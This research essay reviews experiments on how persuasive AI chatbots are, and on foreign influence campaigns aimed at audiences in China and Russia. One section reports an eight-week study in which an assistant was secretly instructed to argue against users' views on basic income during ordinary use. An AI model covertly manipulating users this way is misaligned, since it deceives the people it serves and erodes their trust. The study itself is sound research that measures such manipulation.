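In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Both tried to persuade British participants by text on the same policy questions, and the best people could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Further shift produced by AI (points) |
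|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and looking at what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by about a point, which could easily be chance.

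The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of less than two points.

So the AI was no better than a good debater at making a short argument. Per message, a few fluent experts could persuade people in China about as well as the AI, but they could not talk to a million people at once. The AI's advantage might also shrink on a messaging app where people expect messages of a line or two.

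### Why conspiracy believers change their minds

People in closed societies often hold beliefs that outsiders would like to correct, including conspiracy theories about foreign powers. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why talking to an AI makes Americans less confident in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a model then argued against it. Their average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

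The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to avoid facts and reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other differences could be due to chance, because the experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

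The shorter replies worked at least as well as the longer ones, even though they contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. This seems to contradict the finding that more claims persuade more people. But at 0.3 points per claim, the missing claims would have reduced the effect by only about 2.6 points, a difference that could easily have gone undetected in this experiment. Another possibility is that a few facts aimed at a person's actual reasons persuade better than a long list of others.

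A second experiment compared a conversation with a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points and the conversation by 14.6, while belief moved by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject. Back-and-forth therefore seems less important than chatbot enthusiasts suppose. Conversation had a larger advantage over a written message in the British study, perhaps because the message there was generic and did not address participants' own reasons.

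This supports the view that outside information changes minds once people read it. However, an American who doubts what the chatbot says can check it and find many independent sources that agree. Someone in Russia who checks a claim about the war in Ukraine may find mostly the government's version and reasonably conclude that the chatbot was wrong.

### From opinions to petitions

A campaigner may want people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. The study used 14,779 British adults and eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their full name and email address.

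Talking with an AI raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. These are large effects for conversations that averaged seven minutes, although the researchers had paid participants to take part.

The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because with so few versions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The second experiment provides better evidence. The instruction to provide facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures,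 though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The BBC's broadcasts to occupied Italy seem to have worked similarly, by helping people who were already willing to resist.

Signing a petition carries almost no risk in Britain, but signing a foreign-backed petition about the national AI programme in China could have serious consequences, and a chatbot's arguments would not change that. The British results probably carry over better to safe, private acts, such as reading a report on AI accidents or mentioning the subject to a colleague.

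### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers asked people to discuss a particular subject with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, most people use chatbots for tasks such as planning trips or fixing spreadsheets. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) measured the effect of a chatbot's attempts to persuade people during ordinary use.

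They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight:

- One group kept the ordinary assistant.
- Another got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
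- The rest kept the ordinary assistant but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 percent of participants' votes and the open conversation about 21 percent.

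One reason is that many participants never received the message. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then gave all the groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even so, only 60 percent of the hidden-persuasion group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

Dividing the overall effect by that share gives a rough estimate of the effect on those who did:

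0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

If missing exposure explained the whole gap, an effect of 0.36 on 60 percent of people would have produced an average of about 0.22. The observed average was 0.034, less than a sixth of that.

This calculation assumes that the hidden instructions affected only people whose assistant mentioned basic income, and that nobody in the comparison groups heard the same arguments from their assistant. The first assumption is reasonable, although an assistant that seemed slightly biased might have annoyed people in other ways. The second is not quite true. Velez and colleagues calculate that the instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended side of the argument by 51 percentage points, not 60, so their own estimate is a little higher, at 0.068 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.136. Their estimate also assumes that the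 instructions did not prevent anyone from hearing those arguments. Both estimates are far below 0.36.

Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people in the hidden-persuasion group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as it did in the British study, where about 40 percent remained after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to roughly 0.14. That is still twice the estimate for people who heard the hidden arguments, though it is close to the top of that estimate's margin of error.

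The hidden arguments were also much shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing the arguments more often did not seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions did not change any more.

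The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate test, paid conversations with the same two models about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Before the main experiment, the researchers had also paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that was either positive or balanced about it. The positive version improved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. This result is probably the closest of these to attitudes about AI, because social media is a technology people use every day.

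Participants noticed the hidden persuasion to some extent. They were more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it after the study. Discovery would be more damaging in a closed society, because the government could accurately describe the assistant as a covert influence operation.

Hidden persuasion also requires control of an assistant that people already use. An American AI company has that control in the United States, but a foreign campaigner almost never has it in a country like China. The government there is much better placed to attempt hidden persuasion, though these results suggest that even it would gain little from brief, subtle hints.

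An open conversation works far better, but only with people who want one. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for one week in September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and about 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

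Even if a chatbot strongly persuades the people who use it, average opinion can change little when few people choose to use it. In the Beijing experiment, free access led at most about 2 in 100 students to read foreign news regularly. If 2 in 100 people likewise chose to discuss AI risk with a foreign chatbot, and the conversation moved their opinions by 10 points, average opinion would move by 0.2 points. An article that reached 40 in 100 people and moved their opinions by 1 point would move the average by 0.4 points.

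### Warnings about AI persuasion

Governments can also warn people about chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants were told that AI models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent.

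Telling people which side the model would argue for made no further difference. The warning also did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so people seem to have become more careful about political arguments without rejecting chatbots altogether.

In the conspiracy experiment, by contrast, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, but it still changed their views. Part of the explanation may be that the warning also covered the possibility that the facts themselves were one-sided, which gave people a reason to doubt the evidence as well as the motive. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. The conspiracy experiment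 was also too small to rule out a substantial reduction in persuasion, though its results make a halving unlikely.

A closed society's government could repeat such a warning every day at almost no cost, and apply it only to foreign chatbots. The warning might work less well on people who distrust state media, who are also the most likely to seek out a foreign chatbot. Even a warning as effective as the American one would leave about half of the chatbot's persuasive effect, while blocking the chatbot would leave much less.

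### Experiments inside closed societies

Researchers have tested persuasive chatbots in China, but on health and food. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial in Shanghai and Anhui Province in early 2024. The trial covered 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, in 180 school classes. Researchers randomly chose half the classes to have parents use a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer and which most families there pay for themselves. Within two weeks, 7.1 percent of the parents offered the chatbot had got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent of the others. About 49 percent of those offered the chatbot had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent of the others.

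These parents took a fairly expensive step, so people in a closed society can act on what a chatbot tells them. But the comparison group received only the usual care, so a good leaflet might have achieved some of the same increase. The topic was also their own daughters' health, and officials had no reason to object to the chatbot. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also used conversations with AI, among 813 participants, to study attitudes to genetically modified food in China.

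No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot, foreign or domestic, can change political attitudes in China or Russia. The evidence that conversational AI makes foreign persuasion stronger comes almost entirely from studies of people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, who could speak freely to the chatbot.

That freedom may matter more for a conversation than for an article. A chatbot can answer a person's objections only if the person types them, which creates a written record of political opinions that the authorities in a closed society might obtain. In Kazakhstan, people who followed foreign media were noticeably less willing to answer political questions when reminded of possible surveillance. Such a person might read a foreign article about AI risk without much worry but hesitate to tell a foreign chatbot what they think of their government's AI policy.

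## Whether foreign messages reach people behind censorship

People in China need to have a foreign chatbot on their phones before they can hesitate over what to type to it. The four views differ on how much this matters. If earlier campaigns failed because hardly anyone received their leaflets, broadcasts and emails, a more persuasive message won't fix that. People who put their hopes in conversational AI tend to assume instead that those campaigns failed because their arguments were weak.

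In Beijing, even students with a free, fast VPN mostly ignored foreign news, which suggests that finding an audience is harder than getting past censorship. But those students had to look for the news themselves. A campaign can also send its message to people who never asked for it, and the best test of this approach comes from Russia.

### Emails to wartime Russia

Soon after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Norwegian computer expert named Fabian Falch set up Mail2Ru, a website that helped volunteers use their own accounts to email Russians about the war. The emails linked to independent news. By Falch's count, reported by Harvard Kennedy School, about 550,000 volunteers sent more than 60 million emails. To avoid endangering Russians who answered, the site did not track replies, so the volunteers had little idea whether the emails worked.

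Writing in Time in April 2022, Julia Minson, a Harvard behavioural scientist who grew up in Russia, worried that many Russians would resent the first emails, which were anonymous and accused their troops of killing innocent people. She and her students helped Falch's team write new emails that were half as long and did not blame the Russian people. The new emails used what Minson calls conversational receptiveness, in which the writer acknowledges the other side's view with phrases such as "I understand that" and softens claims with words like "sometimes" and "possibly". In related research, Israelis who read messages from Palestinians during the fighting in Gaza in 2021 thought better of the writer and the argument when the writer expressed interest in their point of view.

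Minson, Erlich and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Authoritarian Censorship via Grassroots Communication Campaigns*, tested how well such emails work. They invited behavioural science experts to design messages that would get Russians to watch an uncensored video about the invasion. They randomly assigned about 260,000 recipients to one of the experts' eleven messages or one of two control conditions. Most of the experts' messages did no better than the controls. The best one nearly doubled engagement with the video, and its advantage held up in a second experiment six months later. The researchers registered their plans for both experiments in advance, so they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

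Luck is unlikely to explain why the best message did so well. If the 13 groups were equal in size, each had about 20,000 people. At an assumed normal viewing rate of 1 percent, 200 people per group would watch the video. If all eleven messages were equally good, chance alone would typically give the top one about 220 viewers, far fewer than the nearly 400 that a doubling implies. The second experiment also removes most of the exaggeration that comes from picking the best of eleven results.

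The failures of the other messages are harder to interpret. If only 0.1 percent of people normally watched, each group would have had about 20 viewers. A message that increased viewing by 50 percent would have drawn about 30, and a comparison with one control group could easily have missed that difference. Some of the experts' messages may therefore have increased viewing without a detectable effect.

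In their abstract, Minson and colleagues give the gain as a ratio, not as a share of recipients. Doubling a viewing rate of 0.1 percent would add one viewer per 1,000 emails, while doubling a rate of 2 percent would add 20. They say that even poorly designed messages can engage large audiences because sending more of them is so easy. At a viewing rate of 0.1 percent, 60 million emails would bring in 60,000 viewers, which is a lot for a volunteer project but only about 1 in 2,400 Russians.

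This experiment does not show whether weak arguments or a missing audience is the bigger obstacle, because the emails were mainly meant to recruit an audience. Better wording brought more people to the video, so reach depends partly on the message, but the number of views doesn't show whether the video convinced anyone. A person who clicks may already doubt the official account of the war, or may want to see what the enemy is saying. In Gruffydd-Jones's experiment in China, people who chose to read foreign criticism hardly reacted to it. The best email may simply have attracted more people who already opposed the war, in which case it changed fewer minds than the number of views suggests. It's also possible that its respectful tone drew in loyal Russians, the viewers the campaign most wanted, who would have deleted an angrier email.

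A third study of why the best message worked produced initial evidence that receptiveness and respect for opposing views are what matter when people live under censorship and repression. Minson had argued for this approach since 2022, so a test by researchers with no stake in it would help. The idea does fit the Chinese finding that a backlash disappeared after people read that the criticism was not aimed at them.

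An email about AI would be less likely to offend a Russian reader than one about the war, but it would also seem less urgent. Email is also declining as a way to reach people. www1.ru's *It survived everything* (2026) reports a survey by Yandex 360, part of a large Russian internet company, in which only 23 percent of respondents used email to correspond with anyone. More used it to register for online services, and many to receive receipts or recover passwords. A stranger's message about the dangers of AI would therefore reach an inbox that its owner may open only to find a confirmation code.

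### Covert accounts and bought views

Some senders pose as local people, hoping to avoid the distrust that foreigners attract. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East, Iran, Afghanistan and Central Asia. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analysed the accounts and found that few people were listening. Fewer than one in five had over 1,000 followers, according to SC Media, and the vast majority of posts got no more than a handful of likes or retweets. At least 60,000 active Twitter accounts engaged with one or more of the removed accounts, but that is few for an operation aimed at several countries over five years.

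Probably few people saw the posts. Follower counts and engagement were low across many countries, some of them much freer than Iran, so readers' fear of getting into trouble canneasily explain the low numbers. Engagement is still an imperfect measure of audience, especially where liking a post can be risky. An Iranian might read a message and agree with it without leaving a trace.

After the accounts' false identities came to light, the Pentagon reportedly ordered a review of its covert online campaigns. DiResta (2026) explains in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that officials feared such methods would damage American credibility even when the information was true. DiResta, who helped write the 2022 report, has since traced seven newer news sites that appear to belong to the same Pentagon-linked family. These sites rely on advertising and do not seem to use fake accounts to spread their articles.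 They disclose American government funding, but in vague terms.

Advertising did get the sites seen. Posts by their main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views, most of them for Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that mostly covered China's activities there. Its 227 Spanish posts averaged about 250,000 views each. Its English account, which posted similar material apparently without promotion, averaged 18 views per post, which suggests that distribution accounted for almost all of the difference.

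However, at least 56 million of the 67 million views were for a site aimed at Latin America, where people can use X freely. A sender can buy an audience only where the advertising platforms operate, and closed societies tend to block them. DiResta found that the network aimed Meta advertisements for its Russian-language site at regions of Ukraine, since Russia has banned Facebook. The Farsi site ran advertisements about internet shutdowns in Iran, but Iranians without a connection could not have seen them.

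People who saw the posts did not necessarily believe them. Some challenged them, and 24 users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims. One user examined the site's account of deforestation in Bolivia and concluded that cattle farming was mainly to blame, not demand from China. Most of the individual claims Grok checked were accurate, but in the replies DiResta read, it never mentioned that the American government had paid for the articles. She found only one user who had worked that out. Others sensed that someone was trying to influence them but did not know who, and one suspected Israel.

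In March 2024 Reuters reported, citing former officials, that the CIA had used false identities on Chinese social media to turn opinion against the government, after President Trump authorised the campaign in 2019. Reuters could not determine what effect it had. The campaign is weak evidence that foreign messages reach people in China, since an agency can run one for years without finding an audience, as *Unheard Voice* showed. But the report gave Chinese officials a true example to cite whenever they blame a domestic complaint on foreign agents, which could hurt a Chinese researcher who worries about AI for her own reasons.

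### Broadcasters and exiled newsrooms

Broadcasting can reach far more people than covert accounts do, but only if the signal gets through. The United States launched TV Martí in 1990 to reach viewers in Cuba, and the Cuban government jammed it from the start. American engineers transmitted from a tethered balloon and later from aircraft. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that fewer than 2 percent of Cubans in telephone surveys since 2003 said they had tuned in to TV Martí or its sister radio station in the past week. Some respondents presumably lied, but even an audience five times larger would have been tiny compared with the one West German television had in East Germany. Better programmes would have made little difference while the signal was jammed.

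A foreign station that people can receive may still lose its funding. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, an American-funded broadcaster based in Prague, provides news in Russian. The German Marshall Fund's *From Tinder to TikTok* describes it as a rare window into reality for millions of Russians, although even five million would be under 4 percent of the population. In 2025 the American government was trying to end its support for the station, and the European Union approved €5.5 million in emergency funding that May. Voice of America and Radio Free Asia have also suffered deep cuts. People take time to find a station and learn to trust it, so one that stops broadcasting for a year or two cannot count on keeping its audience. Anyone who hopes to use these stations to discuss AI in China or Russia is relying on a channel that has shrunk considerably since 2024.

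Exiled Russian journalists offer an alternative that sounds less foreign, because they write for Russians in their own language and know what their readers have heard from the state. CEPA, an American research institute, argues that their work gives audiences inside Russia a coherent picture of reality and a sense of belonging to a community of like-minded people. That helps people who live among official lies, but it does more to encourage readers who already agree than to persuade others. The exiled outlets also face a funding crisis among international donors, a loss of talented staff and growing news avoidance, which censorship only partly causes and VPNs cannot fix.

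In *Demand for Online News under Government Control*, Simonov and Rao analysed records of what individual Russians read online and found that the average reader disliked pro-government slant but had a strong and lasting taste for state-owned outlets. Links from other sites brought much of the traffic, and readers valued the outlets' coverage of subjects that were not politically sensitive. A foreign outlet that publishes only suppressed news therefore competes badly for such readers, even those who would like its politics better. More people might come across an occasional article on loss-of-control risk if the outlet also covered new AI products, jobs and schoolwork, much as East Germans saw the Western news because they had the television on anyway.

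The US State Department has also addressed Russians openly, in videos that CEPA describes. In one, Putin says that sanctions are failing, and then the head of his own central bank says the opposite. This is a sensible answer to distrust, because viewers can reject the American sponsor and still notice that two Russian officials disagree, but it doesn't help the videos reach more people.

Governments rarely close every channel, because doing so harms their own interests. FREE Policy Briefs (2026) cites an estimate that government-imposed internet outages cost the world economy $19.7 billion in 2025. It also describes an argument by Egorov and colleagues that rulers who restrict the media too tightly lose information they need to govern, because nobody independent reports on local officials. These drawbacks help explain why foreign material still gets into China and Russia, but they protect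 any single foreign channel less, because a government can block one website or station with little harm to itself and leave the rest of the internet running.

### Chatbots on either side of the firewall

AI makes it easier to argue well in Mandarin or Russian, but a chatbot, like a news site, can reach only people who are able to connect to it and willing to use it. China blocks ChatGPT and the other leading American chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their services there, and in July 2024 OpenAI moved to cut off Chinese developers who had been building products on its models. A person in Shanghai therefore needs a VPN to get past the government's block and often another workaround for the company's restrictions. People who go to that trouble are likely to resemble the minority of Beijing students who already had a VPN before the experiment began.

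Everyone else in China uses domestic chatbots, which must follow official limits. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would undermine the state. Under a technical standard from early 2024, each company assembles a set of questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it should answer. Officials want chatbots to refuse questions on only a few subjects, since users would soon notice and abandon one that refused everything.

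Outside tests have found limits on how Chinese AI models answer political questions. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI systems, gave 1,360 prompts on politically sensitive subjects to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 refused about 85 percent of them, but Promptfoo had chosen subjects likely to cause refusals, so the figure does not show how often R1 refuses ordinary political questions. In 2026 the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu ran a fairer test, asking Chinese and American models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

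Loss-of-control risk is not an obvious topic for Chinese authorities to put on the forbidden list, so a Chinese chatbot may explain the general argument about as well as an American one. If so, foreign campaigners do not need to get a foreign chatbot into China to make the argument available there, although a Chinese chatbot will explain it only to people who ask. But the authorities could add a serious accident at a Chinese AI company to the list within hours.

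Downloadable models could change some of this. When a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone with a powerful enough computer can download it and run it at home. Conversations with the model then don't travel over the internet, so the firewall can't block them and no company has a record of them. That should reassure people who are afraid to type political opinions into a website. The British experiments showed that small downloadable models can also be persuasive. Developers can also retrain copies to remove official limits. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

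For now, foreign models that run offline probably help people who already have access more than they create new audiences. A new user has to know that the model exists, find a copy, and own a suitable machine, when a free domestic app already does nearly everything else they want. A Chinese company that offered a foreign model to the public would have to make it follow the same rules as any other model. A model running offline also has no information about events after its training, so it could explain why advanced AI might escape human control but could not tell its user about an accident that happened last week. Models small enough for an ordinary phone would lower the practical barriers, but they would not give anyone a reason to ask about AI risk. The eight-week American experiment suggests that the subject seldom comes up unprompted.

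### One million messages

Suppose a foreign group emails one million people in a closed society and invites them to watch a video about loss-of-control risk. The table shows how many would remain at each step from the email to a lasting change of mind. The gain from better wording is the only rate anyone has measured in such a campaign. The other rates are assumptions, even those based on figures measured elsewhere.

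The generous case sets the share who follow the link at 1.6 percent, which is the share of commercial emails that led to a click in SendGrid's *2019 Email Benchmark and Engagement Study* (2019). The recipients of those emails had mostly dealt with the sender before and had nothing to fear from clicking. The cautious case assumes a tenth of that rate.

| Step | Cautious case | Generous case | Basis |
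|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Emails that get past filters to an inbox | 500,000 | 500,000 | Assumed: 50% |
| People who follow the link, with ordinary wording | 800 | 8,000 | Assumed: 0.16% or 1.6% |
| People who follow the link, with the best wording | 1,600 | 16,000 | Measured in Russia: nearly double, rounded up to double |
| People who watch enough to follow the argument | 800 | 8,000 | Assumed: 50% |
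| People who change their minds | 80 | 800 | Assumed: 10%, close to the persuasion rates of Fox News and NTV |
| People still persuaded a month later | 32 | 320 | Assumed: 40%, as for chatbots in Britain |

The campaign ends with 32 to 320 people per million. An effort as large as Mail2Ru's, sending one email to each of 60 million people, would end with about 1,900 to 19,000. The high estimate is ten times the low one only because it assumes that a larger share of people follow the link, so a published viewing rate from a real campaign would improve this estimate more than any further research on arguments.

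A stronger argument would still help. If the link led to a chatbot that convinced 30 percent of its users, three times the assumed rate for the video, the campaign would end with 96 to 960 people persuaded. That would be a large improvement, but more than 999 in every 1,000 recipients would keep the opinion they had before. A government could cancel the gain by improving its spam filters so that a sixth of the emails got through instead of half.

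The table also leaves out people who read the email but do not click. In SendGrid's data, recipients opened 14.5 percent of emails, about nine times as many as led to a click. In the generous case, about 72,500 people would open the email and 56,500 of them would not click. Those 56,500 would see only an uninvited message from abroad. If it annoyed 1.4 percent of them enough to turn them against its argument, they would offset all 800 people persuaded by the video.

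## Whether corrected beliefs become political attitudes and action

Such an email campaign might convince a few hundred people per million of a fact about AI, but they might still not support the policies its organisers want. A viewer in Moscow might accept that nobody yet knows how to control very advanced AI and still think Russia must build it before its rivals do.

The war in Ukraine provides a real example. In July 2023 a Russian rocket struck a historic cathedral in Odesa. *Filtering the News* (Shirikov 2024) describes how Russian state television explained the videos of the explosion. It blamed "inept" Ukrainian air defence and said Russia's precision weapons would have destroyed the cathedral completely if Russia had aimed at it. A viewer who believed this could know about the damage, regret it, and still support the war as much as before.

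Most political attitudes rest on many beliefs, and on loyalty, pride and fear, so they can persist after a person gives up any one belief.

### Correcting false claims about the war

Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, measured this gap in wartime. In November 2022 they ran the same experiment with a total of 3,946 people in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. They randomly assigned each participant to read between zero and three fact checks in Russian, which fact-checking organisations had written to rebut false claims that helped Russia's case.

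In Russia, one of the claims was that the country had never started a war, and another was that the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, had denied Russian involvement in the killings at Bucha. All three fact checks in the Russian experiment came from Re:Baltica, a group of investigative journalists in Latvia, so the experiment directly tested cross-border persuasion.

The fact checks reduced belief in the false claims by an average of 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Russians' beliefs became more accurate, even though much of what they had believed came from their own government. Only one of the fifteen fact checks, in Kazakhstan, made people believe a false claim more.

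Reading more fact checks made no measurable difference to participants' views of the war. This held for their ratings of support for each side and of their feelings towards Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelensky, Russia and Ukraine.

Part of the explanation may be that a small change in one belief can produce only a tiny change in an attitude. Suppose that people who believe a claim one point less strongly also support Russia 0.3 points less. A typical fact check would then reduce support by about 0.06 points:

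0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063 points

If each country supplied about 790 people, the Russian results alone could easily miss a change that small. The pooled results from all five countries would probably show it, but not if the link between belief and support were only a third as strong. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on attitudes but weaker evidence against a small one.

Fear is another possible explanation. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that Russians may have felt safe admitting that a claim was false but not that they had turned against the war. Ukrainians' attitudes did not change either, though they had no such reason to hide a dislike of Russia. But most already disliked Russia so much that their attitudes had little room to move.

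Other evidence suggests that many Russians resist the facts themselves. In the summer of 2020, Shirikov asked Russians to judge whether 50 headlines were true. They believed 55 percent of the true ones and 33 percent of the false ones, making them about as accurate as people in other countries. On political news, Putin's supporters believed 41 percent of false propaganda headlines, while his critics believed 31 percent. Supporters were also almost 40 percent less likely than critics to believe true headlines from independent media. For example, only about 15 percent of supporters believed that Ukraine's economy had grown faster than Russia's between 2016 and 2019.

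The two results can be reconciled because a headline gives readers only a claim and perhaps a source, whereas a fact check sets out the evidence. Readers who look for more evidence on their own may do worse. In a second survey, in early 2022, Russians who judged stories by whether other outlets had also reported them believed more falsehoods, because state outlets repeat one another. A foreign sender who wants Russians to accept a fact should therefore supply the evidence, not just invite them to look it up.

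### Noticing the bias and watching anyway

If correcting individual claims doesn't change attitudes, a campaigner might try to weaken trust in the channels that spread those claims. But Western researchers who tell Russians to distrust state television risk looking like political meddlers. Anton Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev describe a way to avoid this in *Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?*, a 2024 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

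In the autumn of 2023, the researchers recruited over 2,000 Russians for what looked like a series of news-analysis exercises. Participants watched recent broadcasts and counted how often each portrayed Russia, Russian officials and other countries positively or negatively. There were 16 of these tasks, and nobody told participants what to conclude. One group watched only Kultura, an arts channel. The others watched Rossiya-1, the main state channel, alongside either Kultura or RTVI, a private channel with more balanced political coverage. Two weeks after the last task, the researchers asked everyone about their news habits and political views.

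| Channels watched in the study | Got news from RTVI | Got news from Rossiya-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kultura only | 9% | 72% |
| Kultura and Rossiya-1 | 9% | 77–78% |
| Rossiya-1 and RTVI | 23% | 77–78% |

Participants recognised that Rossiya-1 favoured the government and still remembered this weeks later. They did not become more sceptical of the channel, and slightly more of them reported watching it. The exercise seems to have made them more interested in all kinds of news.

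Many Russians apparently don't regard a pro-government slant as a fault, and patriotic viewers may think a channel should take Russia's side. Shirikov found in *Propaganda That Sells* that majorities agreed state outlets were neither independent nor neutral, yet most people still thought their reporting was accurate and complete. Blum (2023) found in *Preferring Propaganda* that regular viewers of state news preferred its content to that of independent outlets even when they didn't know which was which.

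Participants who had analysed Rossiya-1, with or without RTVI, were somewhat less approving of the authorities and more worried about the war. *Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, which appears to report the same experiment using data from 1,176 participants, also reports that support for the regime fell, while trust in state media and use of it did not.

These changes happened mainly among people who were already sceptical. Putin's supporters noticed the bias as readily as his critics did, but did not change their news habits or their opinion of the government.

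That contrast may be slightly overstated. RTVI's audience was 14 percentage points larger in the group that had watched it for the study. If critics made up 40 percent of that group and nobody else responded, about 35 percent of critics must have taken up the channel. That is a lot for a few hours of exercises, so some supporters may have responded too, but too weakly for the researchers to detect. Some participants may also have named RTVI simply because the study had made them watch it.

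### Fact checks and official rebuttals

Governments can use the fact-check format for their own purposes. Russian television programmes and Telegram channels with names like War on Fakes imitate independent fact checkers, using links and annotated photographs, and call reports of Russian attacks on civilians fabrications.

In September and October 2023, researchers tested the effect of such material on 2,949 Russians in an online experiment. Each participant read a short news story about either a missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia, written from a pro-government or an anti-government angle. The pro-government missile story blamed Ukrainian air defence, as state television had done after the Odesa strike. Some participants then read a fact check from the opposite side that called the story fake.

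The fact checks made the stories less believable, by about a quarter of a point on a short rating scale. The pro-government one about the missile attack had roughly twice the effect of any other. None of them changed how much people blamed Russia, Ukraine or the West for the war. But Putin's critics became more inclined to agree that the conflict was too complicated to say who was at fault, by 0.36 points on a scale from −2 to 2. His supporters and undecided people showed no such change.

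The fact checks may have given critics a welcome and respectable reason not to take a stand, since blaming the government is dangerous and often means quarrelling with friends and family. This is more likely than the fact checks merely confusing people, because undecided readers should then have reacted too. The experiment did not measure fear or discomfort, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

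Both the false fact checks and those written in the style of independent journalists seem to have added to the uncertainty, though neither kind had a statistically clear effect alone. A foreign group that rebuts every official claim could therefore leave its most sympathetic readers thinking that nobody knows the truth. After an accident at an AI laboratory, a government could publish enough contradictory detail for worried citizens to decide that the matter was too technical to judge, without having to convince them that the laboratory was safe.

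Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, found that anti-government rumours lowered Chinese internet users' trust in the government and their support for the regime. Official rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours but, according to PoliSciData's summary of the findings, rarely restored trust completely. Here too people changed a belief without a matching change in attitude, though this time to the government's disadvantage. The rumours also show that a factual claim can damage trust quite easily when it concerns the government itself, whereas the false claims about Ukraine were only indirectly connected to how Russians felt about the war.

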